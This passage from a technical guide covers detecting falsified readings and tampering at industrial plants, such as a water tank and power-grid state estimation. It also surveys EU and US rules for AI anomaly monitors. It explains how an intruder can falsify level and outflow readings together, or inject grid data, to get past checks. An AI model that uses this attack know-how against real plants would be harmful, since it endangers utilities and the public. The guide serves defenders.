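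*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) + (volume in − volume out since time 0) ÷ *A*

The rule raises an alarm if the reported level differs from this calculated level by more than a set limit, here 10 cm. In the earlier example, the level reading freezes at 1.70 m but the flow readings stay correct, so the gap grows by 3 cm a minute and crosses the limit after about 3 minutes 20 seconds. The water is then at 1.80 m and would take almost 17 more minutes to reach the float switch and almost 27 to reach the rim.

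The check fails if the intruder also raises the outflow reading to 36 m³ an hour, because the calculated level then stays at 1.70 m as well, even though the tank is filling.

Even without tampering, flow meter errors can trigger a false alarm because they accumulate in the calculated level. If both meters can be wrong by 1%, the calculated level can drift from the reported level by 3.6 cm an hour in normal operation and cross the alarm limit in under three hours. The owner could restart the calculation from the reported level every half hour, but an intruder could then falsify the level by another 9 cm each half hour without triggering an alarm. After two hours, the water would be 36 cm higher than reported. A second check over two hours, with a limit of 20 cm, would detect this.

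*Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes how researchers at SWaT, the water-treatment test plant, derived such rules from the plant's design and added them to the program in each PLC. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that the rules had raised no false alarms in normal operation since a hacking competition at the plant in 2017. However, the rules can't distinguish an attack from a natural fault. An intruder who rewrites a PLC's program can also delete any rules stored there, so they are safer on a separate computer.

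Rules also need enough sensors. Cho and colleagues found that rules extracted automatically from SWaT's data flagged only 13 to 16 of its 36 attacks, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026). Such rules miss attacks on parts of the plant without meters and changes small enough to pass as normal noise. Wolsing and colleagues found that a plain range check caught 23 of the 36, so an owner shouldn't assume that a rule that uses more physics is better.

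Some rules can block a dangerous command as well as raise an alarm. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests that SWaT should refuse a manual command to open a tank's inlet valve when the level is above 800 mm. As the paper notes, this works only if the level reading is correct.

### State estimation in power grids

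Power-grid operators have long used the same idea on a much larger scale. A control centre receives more measurements of power flows and voltages from across the grid than it needs to work out the grid's state, which is the voltage and phase angle at every junction, or bus. State estimation finds the state that best fits all the measurements. Operators use the result to decide, for example, which generators to run.

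The standard check for bad data measures how well the estimate fits. For each measurement *zᵢ*, let *ẑᵢ* be the value implied by the estimated state and σᵢ the meter's typical error. The check computes

*J* = [(*z*₁ − *ẑ*₁) ÷ σ₁]² + … + [(*z*ₘ − *ẑ*ₘ) ÷ σₘ]²

and raises an alarm if *J* is too high. A standard 14-bus test grid with 68 measurements has 27 unknowns, so *J* should be around 68 − 27 = 41 when only ordinary meter noise is present. A threshold of 56.94 gives a false alarm in about 5% of cases.

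In false data injection, an attacker alters the measurements to make the estimate wrong. Near a given operating state, the measurements depend on the state *x* roughly as *z* = *Hx*, plus noise, where the matrix *H* describes the grid. If the attacker adds *Hc* to the measurements, the estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the mismatch becomes

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is the same as before, so *J* doesn't change. At the tank, falsifying the level and outflow together has the same effect.

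That attack requires knowledge of the grid and access to the right meters. Newer attacks need no model of the grid because they use neural networks trained on old SCADA records to produce a complete set of plausible measurements. Liu, Wu and Liu (October 2026) tested three of these attacks on simulated grids in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*. The standard check caught only 1% to 5% of the false data, no better than its false-alarm rate of about 4.5% on true data.

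The false data had too little noise. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to produce the average of the values it expects, and it can't predict each meter's random error. The false measurements therefore fit the estimated state more closely than real ones would, and *J* falls far below normal. The standard check raises an alarm only when *J* is high, so Liu and colleagues added a lower limit. Their two-sided test raises an alarm when *J* is outside the middle 95% of its values in normal operation.

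| Test grid | Network that produced the false data | Median *J*, true data | Median *J*, false data | Caught by standard check | Caught by two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Deep neural network | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14-bus | Autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14-bus | Generative adversarial network | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118-bus | Deep neural network | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
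| 118-bus | Autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
| 118-bus | Generative adversarial network | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

The two-sided test raised a false alarm on about 4% of true data, similar to the standard check. If the estimator ran every 15 minutes, that would be about four false alarms a day. The two-sided test adds almost no computation, because it takes less than a microsecond and uses a number the control centre already computes.

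These detection rates depend on the meters' noise following a bell curve and on each meter's error being independent of the others. With four other kinds of noise, the test caught between 70% and 88% of one of the attacks. Three learned outlier detectors, given the mismatch at every meter, caught at most 6% even with bell-curve noise. They flag data that is far from normal, and the false data was closer to the ideal than real data is.

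Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses the obvious countermeasure of adding realistic noise to the false data, so the high detection rates apply only to the attacks as published. The false data moved the estimate, but the study does not show that the attacker could steer it towards a particular harmful decision.

A similar check could work at the tank. If a level sensor's readings normally vary by a few millimetres, a reading that stays at exactly 1.70 m is suspicious even before the mass balance shows a gap. Replayed readings would pass this check because they contain real sensor noise.

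### A second sensor on a separate path

A second level sensor can expose false readings that pass the mass-balance check, provided the intruder can't alter the readings from both sensors. Connecting both sensors to the same PLC offers little protection against someone who controls that PLC. It is safer to run a separate cable from the second sensor to a recorder that accepts no commands from the plant network. If an intruder then falsifies the main level and the outflow, the second sensor still shows the water rising, and the two readings differ by 10 cm after 3 minutes 20 seconds.

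The sensors should also work in different ways. Foam on the water can mislead an ultrasonic sensor above the tank but hardly affects a pressure sensor at the bottom. Maintenance can undo the separation, for example if a technician calibrates both sensors from one infected laptop.

When two sensors disagree, the owner doesn't know which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but an intruder who controls two of the three can decide the result.

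### Authenticated readings

A common way to authenticate readings is with a secret key shared by the sensor and the receiver. The sensor computes a short code from the key, the reading and a counter, then sends the reading, the counter and the code together. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. It also rejects any message whose counter value it has already accepted, which stops an intruder from replaying old readings.

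An authentication code proves where a reading came from, not that it is correct. If someone raises a tank's pressure sensor 30 cm off the bottom, its level readings will be 30 cm too low, but each will still have a valid code. An intruder who steals the key or takes over the sensor can also produce valid codes.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, recommends secure protocol versions by default, such as Modbus Security in place of Modbus. Owners should justify any insecure protocol with a business case. According to the guidance, encryption may not be feasible in some time-critical safety applications, which then need other protection.

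Many existing sensors can't authenticate their readings. Some send the reading as an electric current, which can't carry an authentication code. An owner can keep such equipment and add gateways that authenticate traffic between parts of the network, an approach known as wrapping. But wrapping protects messages only on the parts of the network that the gateways cover, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. If an intruder changes a reading on the cable between the sensor and the first gateway, the gateway will add a valid code to the false value.

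Owners also worry that security features will interrupt operation. An expired key could cut off the tank's level reading, just as an attack could. The owner needs to plan how to replace keys and decide whether the PLC should stop the pump or keep using the last good reading when a code fails. Using the last good reading is dangerous because an intruder could freeze the reading by corrupting the codes.

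### Physical watermarking

Physical watermarking can reveal when an attacker is replaying old readings. The controller adds a small random test signal, unknown to the attacker, to its commands and checks whether the readings show the signal's effect. Replayed readings shouldn't, because they were recorded before the signal was sent.

In one version, the controller delays its commands by a secret amount. *Time Constant* (2024) tried delays of 5 and 35 seconds on SWaT's first stage, which fills a tank. In the example tank, stopping the pump 35 seconds late would add 1.75 cm of water, and stopping it 5 seconds late would add 0.25 cm. If the level reading fluctuates by 0.5 cm, the effect of the 5-second delay would be indistinguishable from noise. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms, with a stronger watermark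 making an attack easier to detect but control worse.

Suppose the PLC delays each stop by 0, 20, 40 or 60 seconds, chosen at random, so the level overshoots by 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm. An intruder overrides the pump's starter to keep the pump on and sends the PLC the readings from an old cycle. The PLC orders the first stop after about 20 minutes, and the old overshoot has a one-in-four chance of matching the new delay. The PLC orders the next stop after about an hour, but the water reaches the rim after 40 minutes. Without the float switch, one such attack in four would therefore cause an overflow before the watermark exposed it. Watermarking works better for faster processes, because the controller gets more chances to test the readings.

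*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) adds a watermark to the existing control signal, so no new controller is needed, and calculates in advance how much this will reduce performance. In experiments on a SCADA test rig, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017) found that a replay attack went undetected when the controller added no watermark. A watermark that changed over time seems to have only slightly improved detection of two more elaborate attacks on the rig.

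Ordinary disturbances can look like attacks if the test is badly designed. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) showed in simulations of self-driving vehicles that its method could distinguish a sensor attack from wind, while poorly designed tests could not. At the tank, a sudden rise in demand could cancel the expected overshoot, so the test has to account for the outflow.

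Watermarking also relies on secrecy. An intruder who copies the PLC's program may learn how it chooses the delays, and one who can observe the commands as they happen can calculate readings to match. Watermarking only detects an attack, as *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) points out, so staff still have to find and replace the sensor or restart the system.

### Verifying the controller's program

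Every reading may still be accurate after an intruder changes the control program. The simplest way to detect this is to compare the program in the PLC with an approved copy that the owner keeps offline. The comparison reveals even a small edit, such as moving a stop mark from 2.00 m to 2.05 m. An August 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommends checking firmware, the PLC's built-in software, against a "gold copy" and looking for changes in the control logic.

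However, it assumes that the PLC and the engineering workstation report the program accurately. Malicious firmware can change a PLC's outputs without changing its program. Some PLCs can use special hardware or checksums to prove what code they are running, but Zhou and colleagues note that this often requires hardware changes or the vendor's help. An attacker may also be able to change the code after the check but before the PLC runs it.

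SRLR, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, instead checks the PLC's behaviour against the formulas it has recovered. It learns from data, but it doesn't depend on the plant's main monitor, and engineers can inspect the formulas. It can also help when the PLC's program is secret. Several state-owned operators told the researchers that they are not allowed to share their code, even with security contractors.

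The researchers tested it on a simulated controller that keeps a power grid's frequency steady, and on SWaT. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Test | SRLR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| False commands added to the controller's output | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Controller's settings altered | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Controller disabled for short periods | 0.982 | 0.973 |
| SWaT attacks | 0.833 | 0.760 |

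Zhou and colleagues report that performance fell slightly when the altered settings were close to the normal ones, but they don't score those cases separately. The true formula implies normal settings of 2.1, 0.6 and 1.2, and the attack added random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the changes were therefore large, so the score of 0.996 shows little about how well the method would detect a careful attacker who makes small changes. The recovered formula implies about 0.64 for the setting that was actually 0.6, so a change of about 0.04 could be hard to distinguish from the method's own error. All the F1 scores are also best cases, because they use the threshold that worked best on the test data.

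SRLR scored lower on SWaT partly because 11 of the 36 attacks falsified sensors with no fixed relation to the PLC's commands. The researchers used range checks for these. Even with these checks, SRLR missed 28% of attack time steps. It also wrongly flagged 0.68% of normal ones, or about ten minutes a day, partly because the plant was still recovering from attacks. One of its rules cubes a chemical reading and multiplies it by a flow. This fits the data, but an engineer would struggle to recognise it as the pump's control logic.

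Moving the tank's stop mark to 2.05 m would make the pump run 100 seconds too long in each cycle. SRLR might smooth away the extra time as noise, but comparing the programs would reveal the change at once. SRLR would be more useful if malicious firmware kept the pump running while the stored program looked normal. SRLR assumes that the sensor readings are true, so it also needs one of the sensor checks.

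### Network isolation and one-way transfer

Segmentation divides a plant's network into zones and allows only necessary traffic between them. In NCSC's example, a sensor may communicate with its own controller but not with other devices in the same zone. With these limits, an intruder who breaks into the tank's operator screen can't automatically reach the level sensor or the second tank's PLC. Equipment that no longer gets security updates shouldn't enforce these limits, because an intruder may be able to take it over.

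A learned monitor usually needs to receive data but not send commands. NCSC advises owners to copy the plant's historian to a second historian in a buffer network, through a connection that carries data only outward. The monitor can read that copy. An attacker who deceives or breaks into the monitor can't use that connection to start a pump.

A data diode enforces the direction of data flow in hardware, for example with a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so a wrong software setting can't reverse it. During an attack, the owner may be able to disconnect the rest of the plant and still receive its readings through the diode. The copy also gives investigators a record that an intruder inside the plant can't erase, although the intruder can add false data to it.

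A data diode doesn't check the data, so a false level of 1.70 m passes through as easily as a true one. One-way transfer also makes the monitor harder to use, because its alerts need another route to the control room, such as a separate screen, and engineers can't send an updated model back through the diode. A second diode in the opposite direction would restore two-way communication and much of the risk, and NCSC advises against it. A remote pump house that receives commands over a cellular modem can't rely on one-way transfer alone.

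### Safety instrumented systems

The tank's float switch limits the harm even if every reading in SCADA is false. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems to bypass safety measures, which is a good reason not to let a learned monitor delay or override the switch.

A safety system protects only against the hazards its designers chose. If the level reading freezes at 1.70 m while the pump is off, the PLC never restarts the pump, and the tank runs empty in about 57 minutes without triggering the high-level switch. The safety system also can't prevent damage that happens while the process stays within its limits, such as wear from starting and stopping the pump too often.

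The switch may also have failed long before anyone needs it. If such switches fail unnoticed once in 20 years on average and staff test them once a year, the chance that one is broken at a random moment is about (1/20) × (1/2), or 2.5%. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.2%. These figures cover only accidental failures, and an intruder who can read the maintenance schedule may wait for a day when the switch is out of service.

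Attackers also target programmable safety systems. In 2017, they installed the Triton malware on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and engineers discovered it after the controllers shut the plant down. The Siemens models that attackers targeted in August 2026 include safety controllers, and NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that intruders could manipulate interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. A float switch with no network connection avoids this risk, but a refinery may need far more complex safety logic. Its owner should keep the safety controllers on a separate network, restrict who can reprogram them and check their programs against approved copies.

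An attacker who can't disable the safety system may still be able to set it off. Repeated false shutdowns cost money and put pressure on staff to bypass the system.

### Shared weaknesses and extra alarms

Adding checks helps most when they don't share a weakness. The table compares five checks, assuming that the second sensor has its own cable and recorder, that the sensors themselves attach authentication codes to their readings, and that the PLC verifies those codes.

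| Tampering at the tank | Mass balance | Second sensor | Authentication | Program comparison | Float switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level frozen at 1.70 m on its way to the PLC, pump on | Alarm after 3 min 20 s | Alarm after 3 min 20 s | Rejects the reading | No alarm | Cuts the pump at 2.30 m |
| Level and outflow both falsified on their way to the PLC, pump on | No alarm | Alarm after 3 min 20 s | Rejects both readings | No alarm | Cuts the pump at 2.30 m |
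| Level frozen at 1.70 m on its way to the PLC, pump off | Alarm after 3 min 20 s | Alarm after 3 min 20 s | Rejects the reading | No alarm | No effect; the tank runs empty |
| PLC's stop rule deleted, old readings replayed to SCADA | No alarm | Alarm once the levels differ by 10 cm | Works only if SCADA also checks the sensors' codes | Finds the missing rule | Cuts the pump at 2.30 m |
| Level sensor raised 30 cm by hand | Immediate alarm | Immediate alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Cuts the pump at 2.30 m |

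The second sensor does best in the table only because the table assumes that nobody has tampered with that sensor. If one workstation configures the PLC, stores the authentication keys and holds the approved copy of the program, an intruder there could defeat several checks at once. If several checks share a power supply or network switch, losing it could disable them all. To find such weaknesses, the owner can take each computer, cable and account in turn, assume that an attacker controls it, and list the checks that would still work.

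Each check also adds false alarms. Four checks that each raise one false alarm a month would together raise about one a week. CISA warns that such errors distract operators and can cause needless downtime. Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but help the attacker. If the tank had only the mass-balance check and the second sensor, an intruder who falsified the level and the outflow would set off only one of them, so there would be no alarm.

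The owner can base the response to an alarm on how much harm a mistaken response could do. A single alarm could send a technician to read the gauge on the tank, while an automatic shutdown might require two checks to agree or the float switch to trip. This works only if someone can reach the tank in time and knows how to run the pump by hand. CISA warns that staff may lose that skill if they rely too heavily on AI.

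## Laws and standards that apply

Letting a monitor stop a pump by itself, instead of only alerting an operator, may change the monitor's legal status. In the European Union, it could become a high-risk AI system, which brings duties that might not apply to a purely advisory alarm. The table lists the main laws and standards as of December 2026. None of the laws yet requires anyone to test a monitor against false readings or poisoned training data.

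| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who it addresses | Evasion and poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mainly vendors, with some duties for operators | Requires measures against both "where appropriate" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Makers of connected products | Requirements name neither |
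| EU NIS2 Directive | National laws due since October 2024 | Medium and large operators in listed sectors | Names neither |
| NERC CIP (US) | In force; network monitoring from October 2028 | Owners and operators of the main power grid | Names neither |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act | In force since 2018 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Names neither |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary | Owners, integrators and product makers | Names neither |
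| IEC 61508 | Voluntary | Developers of safety functions | Names neither |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance, published in 2024 | Developers of AI for safety functions | Discusses malicious inputs; requires nothing |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems | Requires security tests, with no set method or pass mark |

The standards become binding only where a contract, a regulator or a law makes them so.

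### The AI Act's new timetable

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as pressure equipment, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the rules mainly because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

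If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a monitor before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends when the vendor significantly changes the design. It is unclear under the regulation whether retraining counts as such a change, which matters for a monitor that retrains every week. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

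Once the rules apply, the vendor of a high-risk monitor must manage its risks, document how it works and declare that it meets the requirements. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that this work has to continue throughout development, because compiling the documents afterwards is harder. For critical infrastructure, the vendor can assess compliance without an outside body. The operator must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the monitor and keep its logs.

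Article 15 of the Act comes closest to requiring the tests described in earlier sections. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail. But the article does not specify which attack methods to test, how much access to assume the attacker has, or what success rate is acceptable. A vendor could cite a test with random noise as evidence of compliance, even though the Tennessee Eastman results showed that such a test reveals little about a deliberate attack.

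European standards bodies are writing standards that should fill in some of the detail. A vendor who follows the final versions can presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements. According to Data Protection Report, the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was a draft open to public comment in May 2026, and most of the others were at an earlier stage.

### When a monitor counts as a safety component

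The AI Act's critical infrastructure category covers safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The vendor determines the intended purpose, so a monitor's sales documents and instructions matter as much as the model in deciding whether it is covered.

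Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a monitor must also be used by a critical entity to fall into this category. A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has formally identified under a separate directive on resilience, which gave states until 17 July 2026 to do so. A monitor at a small waterworks that its government hasn't identified would therefore fall outside the category, even if a large waterworks uses the same one. The vendor may not know which customers have been identified, but a customer can require compliance in the contract without revealing its status.

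A monitor used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. In its examples of high-risk and other systems, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes a tool that examines traffic on a power grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to intrusions. Most network intrusion detectors fit this description. But the exclusion depends on purpose, so it may not cover a detector that also warns operators about a failing pump.

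Fault protection is different because detecting dangerous conditions can itself be a safety function. The draft guidelines include AI that detects abnormal behaviour that could lead directly to physical harm, AI that detects worn parts that could do so if neglected, and AI that triggers a safe stop. A monitor that tracks the tank's level to prevent an overflow seems to qualify, whether the cause is a broken sensor or an intruder.

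However, the draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Taken literally, this could exclude a process monitor sold only to detect sabotage, while the same model sold to detect equipment faults could be high-risk. That result is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own example of cameras and radar that protect a power site's perimeter, which it treats as high-risk.

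The examples for anomaly detectors are also hard to reconcile. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a detector as high-risk if it finds anomalies in grid data and supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes a detector that flags such anomalies for a human operator to check, because that detector only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". It also excludes a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage as one precaution among several. Yet the Commission also says that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't affect its class.

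An independent backup may mean that the monitor isn't a safety component, because the European Commission advises considering whether a redundant system could prevent the harm. The tank's float switch is therefore an argument against that classification, but only for the hazards it covers, which don't include an empty tank. An owner who relies on this argument should also keep evidence that the switch works and that an intruder in the control system can't disable it.

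The cautious reading is better for an owner, because the draft guidelines don't bind the courts and predate the amended definition, which has no exception for alarms that a person answers. The Act's recitals also list water-pressure monitoring as a possible safety component. If an acceptance file lists overflow prevention as the monitor's purpose, the owner should plan for the high-risk rules unless a lawyer finds a firm reason not to.

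Most factories fall outside the critical infrastructure category, but their monitors can still be high-risk as parts of regulated products. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. The product must also be a type that an outside body has to assess. Machinery now follows a separate route, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

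### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, vendors must assess a product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any vulnerability in their products, including older ones, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A model that false readings can deceive arguably counts as a vulnerability under the Act.

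The Cyber Resilience Act can be stricter than the AI Act for network monitors. It puts intrusion detection systems in the higher class of "important" products, which need an outside assessment or a European security certificate. A learned network detector may therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules and still need more outside scrutiny than a high-risk process monitor. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a monitor that a utility builds for its own use, because nobody puts it on the market.

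A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the vendor's declaration covers them. The essential requirements include protecting the integrity of data and commands, but they don't mention evasion or poisoning. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals mention both as risks that the vendor should consider for high-risk AI. A buyer should therefore ask for the risk assessment behind the declaration and check whether it covers false readings.

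NIS2 applies to operators, generally those with at least 50 staff, in sectors that include energy, drinking water, waste water, chemicals, food and some manufacturing. Member states had to apply it through national laws from 18 October 2024, but many missed the deadline, so an operator has to check the law in each country where it operates. The directive requires risk analysis, supply-chain security, incident handling and a way of assessing whether the security measures work. Managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

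If a learned monitor is one of an operator's security measures, NIS2 requires the operator to assess its effectiveness. The directive does not prescribe a method, so a detection score on true readings might satisfy an inspector. A test of whether the monitor detects concealed attacks would be stronger evidence.

### Power grids and water utilities in the United States

The NERC CIP standards are mandatory cybersecurity rules for the bulk power system, which consists mainly of large power stations and high-voltage transmission. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes them and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards rank control systems by the effect their loss would have on the grid and set more requirements for high- and medium-impact systems. Local distribution networks are mostly outside their scope.

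The newest standard, CIP-015-1, covers network intrusion detection. It requires owners to collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate what they find. They must also protect the collected data from unauthorised deletion or change. FERC approved the standard in June 2025. Larger control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and other medium-impact sites with external network connections have until October 2030. The standard doesn't require machine learning, and an owner can comply without testing whether altered traffic escapes detection.

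How NERC CIP classifies a process monitor depends partly on how quickly the monitor could do harm. The rules treat a device as a critical cyber asset if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A monitor that estimates a generator's remaining life over 30 days would probably not meet that criterion. One that can trip a large generator probably would, and its owner would then have to control access to it, record its configuration and authorise changes. For high-impact systems, the owner must also test many changes before making them, which could catch a faulty model update. The required tests concern security controls, though, so they wouldn't necessarily include replaying known attacks.

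Water utilities have no comparable federal security standards. America's Water Infrastructure Act requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to electronic and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. For utilities serving fewer than 50,000 people, the current round of plans is due by the end of December 2026. A utility certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has completed both, but it doesn't have to meet a set level of protection.

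The agency tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the order in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. Some states have their own rules, but testing a monitor is still voluntary for most small utilities, the kind of operator that the July 2026 attacks hit.

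### What the technical standards require

IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for industrial cybersecurity. Its parts cover the owner's security programme, the division of a plant into zones, and the development of secure products. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. The upper three correspond roughly to the opportunist, the reprogrammer or resident, and the specialist in the earlier threat model.

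This family of standards requires product makers to carry out penetration tests and to test the defences against threats they have identified. A vendor could include evasion among those threats but is not required to. Systems must also check the syntax and content of inputs that affect control, but a false level of 1.70 m would pass an ordinary check.

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, meaning equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs less than once a year, the grades limit the average probability that it fails when needed:

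| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Successful tests in a row needed to show it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The last column is a statistical calculation that isn't part of the standard, which also requires evidence about design and development. If the tank's float switch is tested yearly, it has a 2.5% chance of having failed, which is in the range for SIL 1. The monitor in the earlier sample test report failed in 20% of the staged disturbances with true readings, so it wouldn't reach even SIL 1, the lowest level. Its failure rate rises to 45% if we include the five disturbances it missed or detected late because of concealment.

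A monitor that rarely fails on average might still not be safe from sabotage. The SIL figures describe failures when a real need arises in ordinary operation, whereas a saboteur looks for the cases the monitor misses. IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and refers to IEC 62443 for guidance. Neither standard sets a test for the learned model itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above.

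ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an attempt to connect AI with functional safety. It classifies AI by whether it forms part of a safety function, can affect one indirectly, or can't affect one at all, and by whether existing safety standards are sufficient to assess the technology. Those standards may be sufficient for a simple threshold rule, but a deep network will usually need additional evidence. The report discusses malicious inputs, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that would include requirements.

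The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has the most direct requirements on AI security. They are set out in the European standard EN 304 223, which began as the technical specification TS 104 223. Developers must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and developers and operators must consider threats such as data poisoning. Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must test it again before deployment. A good evasion test would help meet these requirements, but a much weaker one might too. The standard has no provisions specific to controllers or sensors, such as limits on which readings an attacker can reach.

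### One detector used in two ways

Suppose a European government has identified a water company as a critical entity, and the company buys an anomaly detector for the tank. The vendor sells the detector as a tool to support operators. At first, the company displays the alarms on a screen, and an operator decides whether to stop the pump. Later, its engineers connect the detector to the pump so that an alarm stops it automatically. The table shows the duties once the AI Act's rules apply, assuming the detector isn't covered by an exemption for older systems.

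| Duty | Advice to operators | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act class | Unclear; depends on the stated purpose and on how the Commission settles its examples | Probably high-risk, although the float switch is an argument against |
| Who has the vendor's duties | The vendor, if the detector is high-risk | The water company, because it changed the purpose |
| Evidence on evasion and poisoning | Required only if the detector is high-risk | Required where appropriate |
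| Human oversight | Already part of the use | The company has to design a way to monitor and override the detector |
| Functional safety | No SIL needed if the company claims no risk reduction from the alarm | SIL needed if the company relies on the shutdown for safety |
| NIS2 | Assess the detector's risks | The same duty, but a false alarm can now stop the water supply |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. Under the AI Act, an operator who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment requires the original vendor to supply documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. But the vendor has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A company that might automate the shutdown later should look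 for such a clause before buying.

An automatic shutdown would also let an attacker stop the pump with false readings that imitate an overflow, whereas the same readings would waste an operator's time if the detector were advisory. With the pump stopped and demand at its usual 18 m³ an hour, the tank would run from 2.00 m to empty in about 67 minutes. The amended Act treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so calling the shutdown an efficiency feature wouldn't necessarily keep it out of the high-risk class.

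In the United States, no federal AI law would make the same distinction for a water utility. The utility would have to cover the new connection in its next risk assessment.

### Where the texts leave gaps

In voluntary guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned to the deployment of AI systems into IT environments". They added that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that plants require, and that auditors may struggle to trace a model's decisions. The ETSI documents they recommend are also broadly aligned to IT environments. Testers can often treat each input to an office system separately, but they can't do this with a plant's readings because the readings are linked.

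Industrial standards cover the plant in detail but treat the model as ordinary software. A vendor could show that its monitor has secure updates, strong passwords and a clean penetration test, yet still sell a detector that can miss an attack when an attacker shifts the readings by 1%. An owner can therefore require a deception test in the purchase contract, specifying which readings the attacker may alter, which methods to try and what result would lead to rejection.

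## Deciding whether a monitor may go into service

A purchase contract can require a deception test, but the owner still has to decide what to do with the result. A monitor that a saboteur can deceive may be useful as one source of advice among several but dangerous as the only warning. The fullest official advice on this decision is the guidance CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025.

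### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance has four principles. Owners should:

- understand AI, including its particular risks in a plant, and train staff to work with and without it
- consider whether AI suits the task, what data it needs and what the vendor must disclose
- establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing
- embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people stay in charge and the plant can run if the AI fails.

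This guidance is voluntary. BP and five technology companies that sell security products contributed to it, but CISA tells owners to check first whether an established method meets their need. When it announced the guidance, NSA (2025) advised owners to use AI only where there are "clear benefits that outweigh the risks".

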